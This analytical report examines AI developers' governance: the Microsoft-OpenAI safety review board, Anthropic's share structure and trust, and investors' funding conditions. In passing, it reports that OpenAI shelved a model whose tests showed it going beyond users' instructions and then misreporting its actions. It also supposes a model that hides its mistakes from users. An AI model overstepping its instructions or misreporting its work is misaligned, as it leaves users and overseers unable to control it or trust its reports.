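Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, told Roose (2024), a New York Times reporter, about the first known failure of the review process. In 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

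Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied this, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said that further research had shown that Bing ran "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4. (A flight is a trial of a feature on a limited number of real users.) He added that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

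Microsoft's admission is the best evidence that the test went ahead without the review, because making it was against the company's interest. Kokotajlo's claim that the board did nothing is weaker evidence, since he heard at least part of the story from others. The two accounts may also describe the same decision. If the board reviewed the test late and approved it, as Microsoft says, a worried employee could see that as learning of a breach and letting it pass.

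If Microsoft's spokesman believed his mistaken denial, the company could not easily find out, about two years later, whether it had tested an unreleased frontier model on the public. This suggests that it had no simple record of which trials had gone through the review.

OpenAI's directors didn't learn of the test through any formal channel either. Windows Central, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that an independent director heard about it from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended.

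#### Campbell's testimony

Rosie Campbell worked at OpenAI from 2021 until 2024, when the company disbanded her AGI readiness team. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in May 2026, and she cited the India test as an example of OpenAI's shift from research towards products, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026).

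Campbell did not think the model had posed a huge risk, but she thought OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" and to know that people were reliably following its safety processes, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. That comparison may have helped OpenAI against Musk, but it doesn't bear on whether Microsoft should have waited.

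Microsoft could use part of her testimony in its defence. The trial was small, the model was not very dangerous, and the board eventually approved the test, so waiting might have changed nothing. A small trial can also be a safety measure. In its 2023 paper, Microsoft listed gradual release as one way it managed the risks of Bing's chatbot, because it could fix problems before more people used the product.

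This defence relies on hindsight, though. The review was partly meant to find out what a model could do, so nobody could be sure beforehand that the risk was low. The companies could sensibly have exempted small trials from review, but Shaw didn't claim that they had, and the board's later approval suggests that the companies thought this test needed review.

### What did the board do with GPT-4?

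According to Microsoft's paper, its staff worked with OpenAI on extensive adversarial testing of GPT-4 before the model's launch, then ran many further rounds on Bing's chatbot before a limited preview. In Roose's paraphrase, Shaw told him that a "predecessor" of the safety board reviewed and approved the early 2023 release. This seems slightly inconsistent with Microsoft's paper, which dates the joint board's processes to 2021. The companies may have reorganised or renamed the board in between.

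The closest case to a refusal involved features of GPT-4 rather than the model itself. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Of the two it had not approved, one reportedly let users fine-tune the model for particular tasks, and the other used it as a personal assistant.

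The review board may have rejected these two features, asked for changes, or not reached them yet. In any of these cases, it had at least not approved everything automatically. But there is no public evidence that OpenAI delayed either feature as a result. The directors had been told that the approvals were already in place, and Toner found the error only because she checked.

Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft of the risks of building a Bing chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft went ahead. If the report is right, this reversed the usual picture of a partner restraining a developer. A joint board could in principle have turned OpenAI's warning into a formal objection, but either OpenAI's representatives didn't object or their objection wasn't enough to stop the launch.

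Kokotajlo's general impression, in Roose's words, was that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the joint board, "rarely seemed to slow anything down". That is consistent with a few delays that never became public. Staff may also have fixed problems while preparing documents for the board, which would have improved models without delaying their release. Microsoft's paper gives no example of this, though one would have been relevant there.

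### Murati's testimony

The second known test of the process took place inside OpenAI. Murati, who was chief technology officer at the time, testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 successor to GPT-4. She checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). She answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had told her the truth.

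AI Directory reports that Murati also said she made sure the model went through the board anyway. So OpenAI did not skip the review, though there was either an attempt to skip it or a misunderstanding that might have led to it being skipped. It isn't known whether the board then asked for any changes.

Murati's testimony is good evidence that Altman's statement was wrong. She gave it under oath, and she had checked the statement with the person best placed to know. It is weaker evidence that he lied, as some reports put it, because he could have misunderstood his lawyers. Murati said her complaint was about leadership and clarity. OpenAI has said the matter was not a big deal, and nothing reported from her deposition suggests that the model was dangerous.

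The episode matters more for what it suggests about who decided whether a model needed joint review. Murati took the matter to OpenAI's general counsel, so she evidently thought the legal department's view mattered. If OpenAI's lawyers could rule that a model fell outside the review, OpenAI could decide alone whether the joint board saw it, and Microsoft might never have known there was a question.

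Murati was probably talking about the joint board, since the name is the same, but Futurism's *Under Oath* called the body she described an "internal safety board", as though it belonged to OpenAI alone. If she did mean a different board, her testimony concerns OpenAI's own discipline and is little evidence of whether Microsoft acted as a check.

### Separate reviews

It is unclear whether the joint board still exists. Shaw discussed it in June 2024 without suggesting it had closed, and neither company appears to have announced its end. But the partnership terms they published in October 2025 and April 2026 don't mention it, and the October terms refer only to "appropriate safety guardrails". If the review was a practice rather than a contractual duty, the companies could have let it lapse without telling anyone.

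OpenAI has built up its own reviews. By May 2024, its Safety Advisory Group was reviewing reports on models' capabilities and making recommendations before release, according to an OpenAI update quoted in a letter to Altman from US Congress members Warren and Trahan. That month, OpenAI also set up a Safety and Security Committee of four directors. Fortune (2024) pointed out that one of them was Altman, whose decisions the committee would have to examine. A safety committee of the OpenAI foundation's board now holds the approval right that OpenAI promised California.

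Microsoft's 2023 paper describes a separate review that followed the joint one. Microsoft tested each model inside the finished product, where it could add protections and measure whether they worked. Microsoft could continue this review without the joint board, but it can hold back only Microsoft's products, so OpenAI could still release the same model through ChatGPT.

The two clearest cases of an OpenAI release being held back are from 2026, and the reported causes did not come from the partnership with Microsoft. In June, the White House demanded safety checks on GPT-5.6, and Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview period, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026). In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to Eastern Eye's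 *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Release After Safety Tests Raise Concerns* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reported that the tests had found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done.

The September decision shows that a developer may stop a release without a partner forcing it to. It also suggests that the joint board's apparent lack of refusals had little to do with being unable to find problems before launch, because OpenAI's own tests could find serious ones and its managers were willing to act on them at least once.

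### A review that costs nothing to skip

The Deployment Safety Board's process set out what triggered a review and who made the decision, but there was no known remedy if a company went ahead without the board. Suppose Microsoft would gain $10 million by starting a trial a month before the board finished its review. If the only consequence is that the board reviews the trial later, Microsoft does better by not waiting. If there is a penalty for skipping the review and a one in four chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $40 million for Microsoft to do better by waiting.

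The board may have been unlikely to notice a release that skipped the review. By Kokotajlo's account, it learned of the India test because Bing behaved oddly in front of users. A model that behaved well in public but had a dangerous ability that few people tried to use would probably have attracted no reports. The board was therefore least likely to hear about the risks that a pre-release review is best at finding.

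Approval after the fact made the problem worse because it excused the failure to get approval beforehand. By the time the board considered the India test, refusing would have meant admitting that the companies had exposed the public to an unapproved model. Approving it was easier and let Microsoft say truthfully that the test had been approved.

Skipping the review had some informal consequences. The India test was among the events that reportedly damaged the directors' trust in Altman before they dismissed him in November 2023, and it came up again in court in 2026. But these consequences came long after the test, and they mainly affected Altman and OpenAI, although Microsoft had run it.

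Because there was no penalty, the review depended on individuals. Murati checked what Altman had told her, and the model got its review. Nobody is known to have made a similar check before the India test. According to Shopifreaks, former OpenAI director Tasha McCauley testified on the same day as Campbell that it was "very suboptimal" for such decisions to depend on one chief executive, and she argued for stronger government regulation.

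## Does denying investors a vote protect a developer's safety decisions?

OpenAI gave its largest investor approval rights and a role in reviewing releases. Anthropic has mostly done the opposite. Amazon and Google own large stakes in the company but can't vote on who runs it, which makes it very hard for them to replace a board that delays a product for safety reasons. But denying them a vote doesn't make the board cautious, and the partners still have a lot of commercial influence.

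### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before its November listing, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
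| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | None |

Amazon can't vote its Class N shares. However, when a partner sells Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally turn into Class A shares, which the buyer can vote.

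The founders' voting power depends little on how much of Anthropic they own. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has 846.8 million shares, or about 5% of the company, so the seven founders together own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They would then own about 2% of the company but still hold 50.1% of the general vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help protect the founders from outside shareholders.

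This insulation has a gap when most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, because the Class F votes then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If the founders are deadlocked over a board candidate whom 60% of Class A votes favour, the candidate also gets 60% of the Class F votes and wins, so the other shareholders have in effect decided the election. The Class F share also disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders remaining in it for 90 days.

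### What Amazon and Google gave up

Google accepted similar limits long before the listing. Data Center Dynamics reported that, according to court filings from early 2025, Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could own no more than 15%. It had invested more than $3 billion but had no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings.

Google has since invested much more, but its position seems to have changed little. It holds Class N shares, and EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's November projection put Google's stake at 13.7% after the listing. It is unclear whether the 15% ceiling still applies.

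Amazon's 12% limit protects Anthropic only weakly because Amazon can waive it. Its clearest known effect has been to keep part of Amazon's investment as debt. Neither company's limit affects its voting power, since a partner with 30% of Anthropic in Class N shares would still have no ordinary votes.

The lack of votes matters more. On the November projection, Amazon and Google together would own 28.4% of Anthropic. If each share carried one vote, they would have the same percentage of the votes, and a larger percentage of those cast if many small shareholders didn't vote. That might be enough to decide a contested board election.

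Other investors lost influence when Anthropic listed. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board just before the listing. Ordinary shareholders elected two of its seven members, holders of voting preferred shares elected one, and the trust elected four. Under earlier versions of the company's charter, certain matters listed in an unpublished agreement needed approval from either the preferred shareholders' director or 61% of the board, which meant five of the seven votes. On these matters, a proposal with four supporters would therefore pass only if that director was one of them.

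Together, the trust and the founders' company can now elect every director, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

### How the trust works

Public benefit corporation law lets directors put safety ahead of profit, but it doesn't stop unhappy shareholders from voting them out. Anthropic's trust is meant to address this problem. The company wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have the right "accountability and incentives" when its decisions could have consequences far beyond the company. Directors chosen by people with no money at stake should find it easier to accept a loss of revenue.

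The trust at first elected one of Anthropic's five directors, and was to elect a second and then a third as time passed or the company raised more money, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by the trust's designers published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors in consultation with the company.

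Popular AI notes that the registration statement gives the trustees no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy. They can advise, and they get advance notice of some important actions. The examples loops gives are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of Anthropic's shares. If the trustees object to a release, their main recourse is to replace the directors they elected, which may take longer than the release itself.

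This power also depends on the trustees using it. Jay Kreps, a director they had elected, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could normally break a tie. So for more than four months, the trust's directors couldn't outvote Amodei without support from another director elected by shareholders, even though the trust had the right to elect a majority.

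The trust has had vacancies and turnover. Lichtenberg reported that in October it had four trustees, two of whom had joined since June, and one empty seat. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, was not among them. New trustees serving one-year terms probably have to rely heavily on what the company's managers tell them.

### Who can override the trust

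In 2023, the designers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust explained that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. They called this a "failsafe" that protected shareholders' interests. Anthropic didn't publish how large that majority had to be at the time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the trust had real power.

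An old version of the charter suggests how large such a majority might be. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a change to the trust's provisions could be approved in two ways. One required 85% of the general voting power. The other required separate approval from several groups, including 75% of the votes of most preferred shareholders. Neither counted non-voting preferred shares, so a partner that held only those could not have helped remove the trust.

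In June, Fortune (2026) called the investors' power to end the trust a "kill switch". By October 2026, the charter contained no override that worked without the trust's consent, so a writer named loops inferred that such an override must be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

Rijo lists the trust agreement among the exhibits Anthropic filed three weeks after loops wrote, which largely resolves the complaint about secrecy. The power to overrule the trust also seems to have passed from investors to insiders. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule it. Outside shareholders probably can't do so without the founders, because all Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the general vote.

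This result is mixed for safety. Anthropic's staff know more about its models than its investors do, and many of them may care more about the risks. But they also own shares, and they would be judging a dispute about their own work. At OpenAI in 2023, a popular chief executive and most of the employees defeated a board that had the legal right to dismiss him, and a similar alliance at Anthropic would have a formal way to win.

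The trust is likely to become more powerful after the founders leave. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), once the Class F share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election each year. Outside shareholders would then need longer to replace the directors they elect.

### A delayed model

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a new model in January. Its tests show that the model sometimes hides its mistakes from users, so the board delays the release by three months. Amazon has already promised the model to its cloud customers and wants it in January.

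Amazon can't order the developer to release a model. Shareholders with votes normally can't either, because under Delaware law the board manages the company, but they can elect new directors who will reverse a decision to withhold it. Amazon has no votes, so it would need to persuade people who do.

Amazon might first try to end the delay through the public investors. If they all backed candidates who favoured an early release, they would have at most 49.9% of the votes against the founders' 50.1%, and would lose. If the founders were deadlocked, the public investors could win, but only the seats that the trust doesn't fill. On a board of seven with no vacancies, they could win three seats, and the trust's four directors could keep the delay in place.

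The trustees could replace those four directors but have no financial reason to. The founders and employees could overrule the trust if they wanted the January release. Amazon's best chance is therefore to convince the people who run Anthropic, using commercial pressure if necessary. The share structure works as intended here, provided the founders support the delay.

A structure that prevents a partner from forcing a release also leaves it unable to stop one. Suppose the board wants to release the model in January, but Amazon's own engineers think it is too dangerous. Amazon has just as little power over the board as before. It could perhaps refuse to offer the model on its own cloud, but Anthropic could still sell it directly and through Google and Microsoft.

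### Influence without votes

Investors' money gives them less influence over Anthropic than it once did. The company had $112 billion in cash and $19 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026). It has since raised more from its listing. Amazon has at most $15 billion of its April 2026 commitment left to pay, and Anthropic could probably survive without that money.

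Anthropic's computing commitments would put pressure on its board during a long delay even if nobody at Amazon or Google complained. The commitments total $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is nearly seven times the cash and investments Anthropic held in June. It can pay only if its revenue keeps growing, and a long delay would reduce revenue while many of the bills continued to arrive. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes The Register's observation that much of Anthropic's computing power depends on "customers who are also competitors".

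The partners also help sell Claude, so Amazon could respond to a delay by promoting its own models or OpenAI's. Kedrosky notes that customers who pay by usage provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. These customers can switch to a competitor quickly unless they have made other commitments.

Amazon could even offer jobs to a developer's unhappy staff, as Microsoft did in November 2023. Rijo reports that Anthropic's employees lose their Class E shares if they join a rival. But those shares carry only votes, so an employee who left would lose no money by giving them up.

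Public investors also have some influence of this kind because they can sell their shares, even though they can't win a vote against united founders. A lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and would reduce the value of shares held by its employees, some of whom recommend when to release models.

### Is the trust a safety body?

Anthropic argues that the people this structure protects will use their freedom well. Its filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL. The founders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares support this argument to some extent, because they would gain less from a rushed launch. An academic paper described in Fortune also argued that Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's, but that Anthropic had not resolved the tension between mission and profit.

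Mowshowitz is more sceptical. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' careers support that description. In October the trust consisted of the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist who advises the government on security. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, though Anthropic describes the trust as having expertise in it.

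Technical knowledge may be less useful to the trustees than judgement and independence, because they choose directors and don't evaluate models. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan's industry has long experience of delaying products until trials are complete. But the trustees still need to recognise when a director has become too willing to accept risk, and their formal powers don't guarantee them the information to do that.

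Management also has a say in choosing directors. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having a fully independent nominating committee. According to KSL, Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

A more basic objection is that the structure protects whatever the insiders decide. Public investors might one day be more cautious than the founders. Pension funds, for example, might prefer a slower release because they own shares in thousands of companies that a serious AI accident could harm. Founders who voted together could outvote them as easily as they could outvote investors who wanted a faster release.

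Anthropic's safety policy shows that insiders can change a developer's safety commitments. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to "temporarily pause training" if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites a critic who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, as The Next Web reported in November. At least one investor, Google, had no votes it could have used to demand the change.

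Competition may explain the change better than pressure from shareholders. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as saying that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also finds that the company's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Founders who believe this have a strong reason to hurry, even if no investor can vote them out.

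## Do conditions on funding reward caution or speed?

An investor without votes can still influence a developer by attaching conditions to its funding. The known conditions mostly reward growth, such as higher revenue, more computing capacity or a stock market listing, and none of those disclosed concerns safety. The largest commitment with a public contract is the one Amazon made to OpenAI in February 2026, although Amazon redacted some of the contract's most important terms.

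### Three ways to trigger $35 billion

Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), a letter agreement signed on 27 February, follows a first purchase of 21,812,252 preferred shares in OpenAI for about $15 billion. The letter commits Amazon to buy another 50,895,254 shares for $35 billion, at the same price of about $687.69 each. This second purchase can happen in three ways.

| Route | Who starts it | When Amazon pays |
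|---|---|---|
| Amazon chooses to buy some or all of the shares | Amazon, by written notice | Normally on the sixth business day after the notice |
| A "Mandatory Funding Event" | OpenAI, which must notify Amazon within two business days | Five business days after Amazon receives the notice |
| A planned stock market listing in the US | OpenAI, which must notify Amazon at least six weeks before the likely date | Four weeks after the notice, or five business days after OpenAI publicly files its registration statement, whichever is later |

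Amazon blacked out the definition of Mandatory Funding Event. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the notice to investors that accompanied the letter, describes the event only as OpenAI "meeting specified milestones", and the plural suggests more than one test. OpenAI has to tell Amazon that the event has occurred, but readers can't see whether Amazon or an outside expert could dispute that claim.

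The listing route is easier to check. Amazon's payment could fall due once OpenAI had given notice and publicly filed its registration statement, before its shares began trading.

The fixed price also makes the commitment partly an option for Amazon. If OpenAI's shares rose to $1,000, Amazon could pay $35 billion for shares worth $50.9 billion, so it would probably buy without waiting for a milestone. If they fell to $500, Amazon would rather not buy, but it would have to pay about $9.6 billion more than the shares were worth if a milestone were met. The milestone therefore matters most to OpenAI when its shares have fallen, which is also when its managers might be most tempted to cut safety tests short to reach it.

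### When Amazon could refuse

Even after a trigger, Amazon did not have to buy while OpenAI was in bankruptcy proceedings, had a signed agreement to sell itself, or lacked a required regulatory approval. Amazon could also refuse if OpenAI had broken its promises to Amazon in some important way, or if OpenAI's statements about itself in the share purchase agreement were seriously untrue. OpenAI's chief executive or chief financial officer had to certify that neither was the case.

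Three other conditions are hidden, two about commercial agreements and one about "Specified Events". Elsewhere, the letter required OpenAI to report a Specified Event within two business days of its senior managers learning of it, so one could presumably happen without their knowing at first. Such an event would normally suspend the payment, because Amazon would have to pay once the event ended. It would cancel the payment only if it began before a listing and was still going on 12 months afterwards.

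A government investigation or a court order would fit that description. A serious accident involving one of OpenAI's models might also fit, but the visible text doesn't single out accidents.

Amazon could waive the conditions that protected it, but any other change needed both companies' written consent. Either company could ask a court to order the other to meet its obligations, but outsiders could not enforce the letter. The commitment was due to expire on 31 December 2028, or earlier if the companies' separate collaboration agreement ended.

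### Was the hidden milestone AGI?

Two days before the companies signed, The Information reported that the $35 billion might depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public. It cited three people involved who had communicated with OpenAI's executives, and said the companies were still negotiating. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Sharma, *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*).

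The report was right about the listing, which makes its claim about AGI more credible, but the companies may have changed the milestone in the last two days of negotiation. The visible text of the letter doesn't mention AGI. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (May 2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that the milestone was AGI, but the newspaper may have relied on some of the same sources.

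Altman's remark to CNBC on the day of the announcement is literally consistent with the press reports, although it seemed to deny them. "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," he said, as GeekWire reported. This rules out only a contract like Microsoft's, in which a partner loses rights at AGI. A contract that pays OpenAI when it reaches AGI doesn't stop at that point.

### Amazon paid within five months

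Amazon had paid the first $15 billion and still owed up to $35 billion, according to its report for the first quarter of 2026, which Calcbench quotes. According to Sina's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资* (2026), Amazon disclosed in its next quarterly report, on 31 July, that it had completed the full $50 billion investment.

The listing terms can't have obliged Amazon to pay by then, because they required a public registration statement and OpenAI's was still confidential. So either Amazon chose to buy early, OpenAI reached the hidden milestone, or the two companies agreed on a different date. A voluntary purchase seems most likely because neither company is known to have announced a milestone, but this is weak evidence.

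Calcbench concluded in May that Amazon would owe only $15 billion unless OpenAI went public or achieved AGI. This fairly described Amazon's obligation, but Amazon could also choose to pay the rest at any time. If it did so before either condition was met, the conditions would not determine whether OpenAI received the money.

The early payment also removed a possible source of pressure. OpenAI already had Amazon's money when Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in September, partly because of events in AI safety. Preparing for a listing may encourage some caution, since a serious accident could ruin it, but if the $35 billion had still depended on a listing, postponing one for safety reasons would have meant waiting longer for the money.

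### Revenue targets and computing capacity at Anthropic

In April 2026 Google agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic immediately, at a valuation of $350 billion, and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). These are the revenue targets, with figures redacted, that Rijo found in Anthropic's filed contracts.

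It is unclear how much Google still has to pay. Zinner puts the remainder at up to $20 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Adding it Up* that Google's parent, Alphabet, discloses a $20.0 billion commitment to an unnamed "private company." If that company is Anthropic, Google may have paid another $10 billion since April, or the press reports may have counted something differently.

Google could also buy up to $10 billion of non-voting shares at the price set for Anthropic's stock market listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Any purchase would reduce the funding left under the linked agreement. The option apparently did not depend on revenue, so Google, like Amazon with OpenAI, could invest some of the money before the developer met its target.

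#### How a revenue target makes delay more expensive

Suppose a developer needs $20 billion of sales in a quarter to receive a $10 billion instalment. It expects $21 billion if it launches a new model on time, and $18 billion if it delays the launch by three months to finish safety tests. The delay would cost the developer the instalment as well as $3 billion in sales that quarter.

The effect of missing the target depends on whether the developer can still get the money later. If the investor will pay a quarter later, the developer can borrow $10 billion in the meantime at 8% a year, which costs about $200 million, a small amount compared with the lost sales. But if the offer expires at the end of the quarter and no one else will invest, the developer loses $10 billion of funding because it missed the target by $2 billion. A manager who knows this may be reluctant to approve the delay.

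Anthropic may be much closer to the first case. Its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, so it may be able to meet Google's targets without rushing. But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that Anthropic's fixed computing commitments could reduce its profit margins if demand slowed. Anthropic could then miss an instalment of funding when it most needed cash to pay its suppliers.

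#### Capacity targets

The filed contract ties Amazon's funding for Anthropic to units of computing capacity, although Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record* cites CNBC's description of the conditions as "commercial milestones".

Amazon's accounts explain why reports of the amount differ. EconoTimes found that Amazon invested $5 billion in one Anthropic funding round in the second quarter of 2026 and another $5 billion in the next round. The second payment came from a $20 billion facility, leaving $15 billion available. So Amazon agreed to invest up to $20 billion beyond its initial $5 billion, as the press reported in April, and had paid $5 billion of that by the end of June. It isn't clear whether Anthropic had reached a capacity milestone by then.

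A capacity target puts less direct pressure on a launch date than a revenue target does. Anthropic can receive chips while it holds a model back for testing, and how soon it meets the target depends partly on Amazon's deliveries. But the condition still rewards expansion. More chips let Anthropic train larger models, and it then needs revenue to pay for the chips.

### Restructuring deadlines and payment dates

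Some of OpenAI's earlier investors made their funding conditional on a change to its legal structure. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could reportedly ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In 2025 SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, and said it might reduce its investment to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

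In October 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline, OpenAI finished a restructuring that removed the caps on investors' returns. This is the clearest case of funding conditions helping to change how a frontier developer was governed. OpenAI had other reasons to restructure, but SoftBank's condition made it costly to keep the old structure even a few months longer.

The deadline probably helped everyone whose consent OpenAI needed, including Microsoft, because OpenAI stood to lose money if the talks dragged on. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety commitments before they let the restructuring go ahead. SoftBank's condition had no known safety purpose, but it may have given the attorneys general more bargaining power.

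Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, announced in September 2025 that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI brought new data centres with Nvidia's chips into operation. This was another capacity condition. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that by February 2026 the plan was for Nvidia and SoftBank to invest $30 billion each, in three instalments over the year. If the dates were the only condition, OpenAI would have received the money whether or not it delayed a model.

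In November 2025, Nvidia also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 funding round included "a portion" of this money. The words "up to" may mean the rest depends on conditions, but none is publicly known.

### The conditions compared

In the table, "yes" means a company has disclosed a condition of that kind, and "reported" means only the press has described it. A question mark means blacked-out text in the Amazon letter could plausibly contain such a condition. A dash means none is known.

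| Funding | Revenue | Capacity | Listing | Restructuring | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2024 round, $6.6bn | – | – | – | Reported | – | – |
| SoftBank-led round for OpenAI, 2025, up to $40bn | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Nvidia's 2025 plan for OpenAI, up to $100bn | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Nvidia and SoftBank to OpenAI, 2026, $30bn each | – | – | – | – | – | – |
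| Amazon to OpenAI, 2026, second payment of $35bn | ? | ? | Yes | – | Reported | ? |
| Nvidia and Microsoft to Anthropic, up to $15bn | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Google to Anthropic, up to $30bn after the first $10bn | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Amazon to Anthropic, up to $20bn after the first $5bn | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |

No investor is known to have made a payment conditional on a developer passing a safety test, completing an outside review or following its published safety policy. The nearest thing is Amazon's right to refuse to pay if OpenAI's statements about itself were seriously untrue. A major accident might make some of those statements untrue, but most of them had to be wrong enough to have a "Material Adverse Effect", which in financing contracts usually means serious damage to the company's business. An accident that hurt other people but didn't reduce OpenAI's sales would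 probably not meet that standard.

The redacted text could contain a safety condition. A Specified Event might be a safety failure, or the hidden milestone might require a new model to pass certain tests. OpenAI may also have made promises about safety in the share purchase agreement, the investment letter or the collaboration agreement, none of which Amazon attached to its filing. But both companies would have had good reasons to publicise a safety condition, and neither is known to have mentioned one.

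### Paying a developer to reach a threshold

If the press reports about AGI were right, Amazon's commitment and Microsoft's AGI clause both depended on OpenAI reaching AGI, but for almost opposite purposes. Microsoft would have lost some of its rights, while OpenAI would have received up to $35 billion from Amazon within about seven business days.

OpenAI would have had a financial reason to declare AGI early in either case, but Amazon would have had less reason than Microsoft to dispute the claim. Amazon would have bought shares at a fixed price of $687.69 each in a company that had just invented something extremely valuable, so it would have wanted to object only if it thought the shares were worth less than that.

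The payment would also have come just when the developer had good reason to stop and study its new system, which would have been more capable than any before it. The $35 billion would have made it easier to train a successor or to offer the system to many more customers. The company could have spent the money on testing instead, but the known terms did not require that.

A capability payment might, however, reduce the vagueness that Fletcher and Khan feared from the AGI clause. A developer that earns money for proving its system is highly capable has a reason to test it thoroughly and share the results with its investor. That could help safety if the tests also covered dangerous abilities and someone acted on the results. A test designed only to trigger a payment would measure success at valuable work and might not show whether the system deceives its users.

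### Why investors pay in stages

Investors had ordinary financial reasons for these arrangements. Suppose a developer has a 40% chance of failing before a second payment is due, which would make its shares worthless. An investor who pays $50 billion at the start would lose $20 billion on average. An investor who pays $15 billion first and can withhold the other $35 billion would lose $6 billion on average. Paying in stages also lets investors learn more before they pay the rest, and gives managers a goal.

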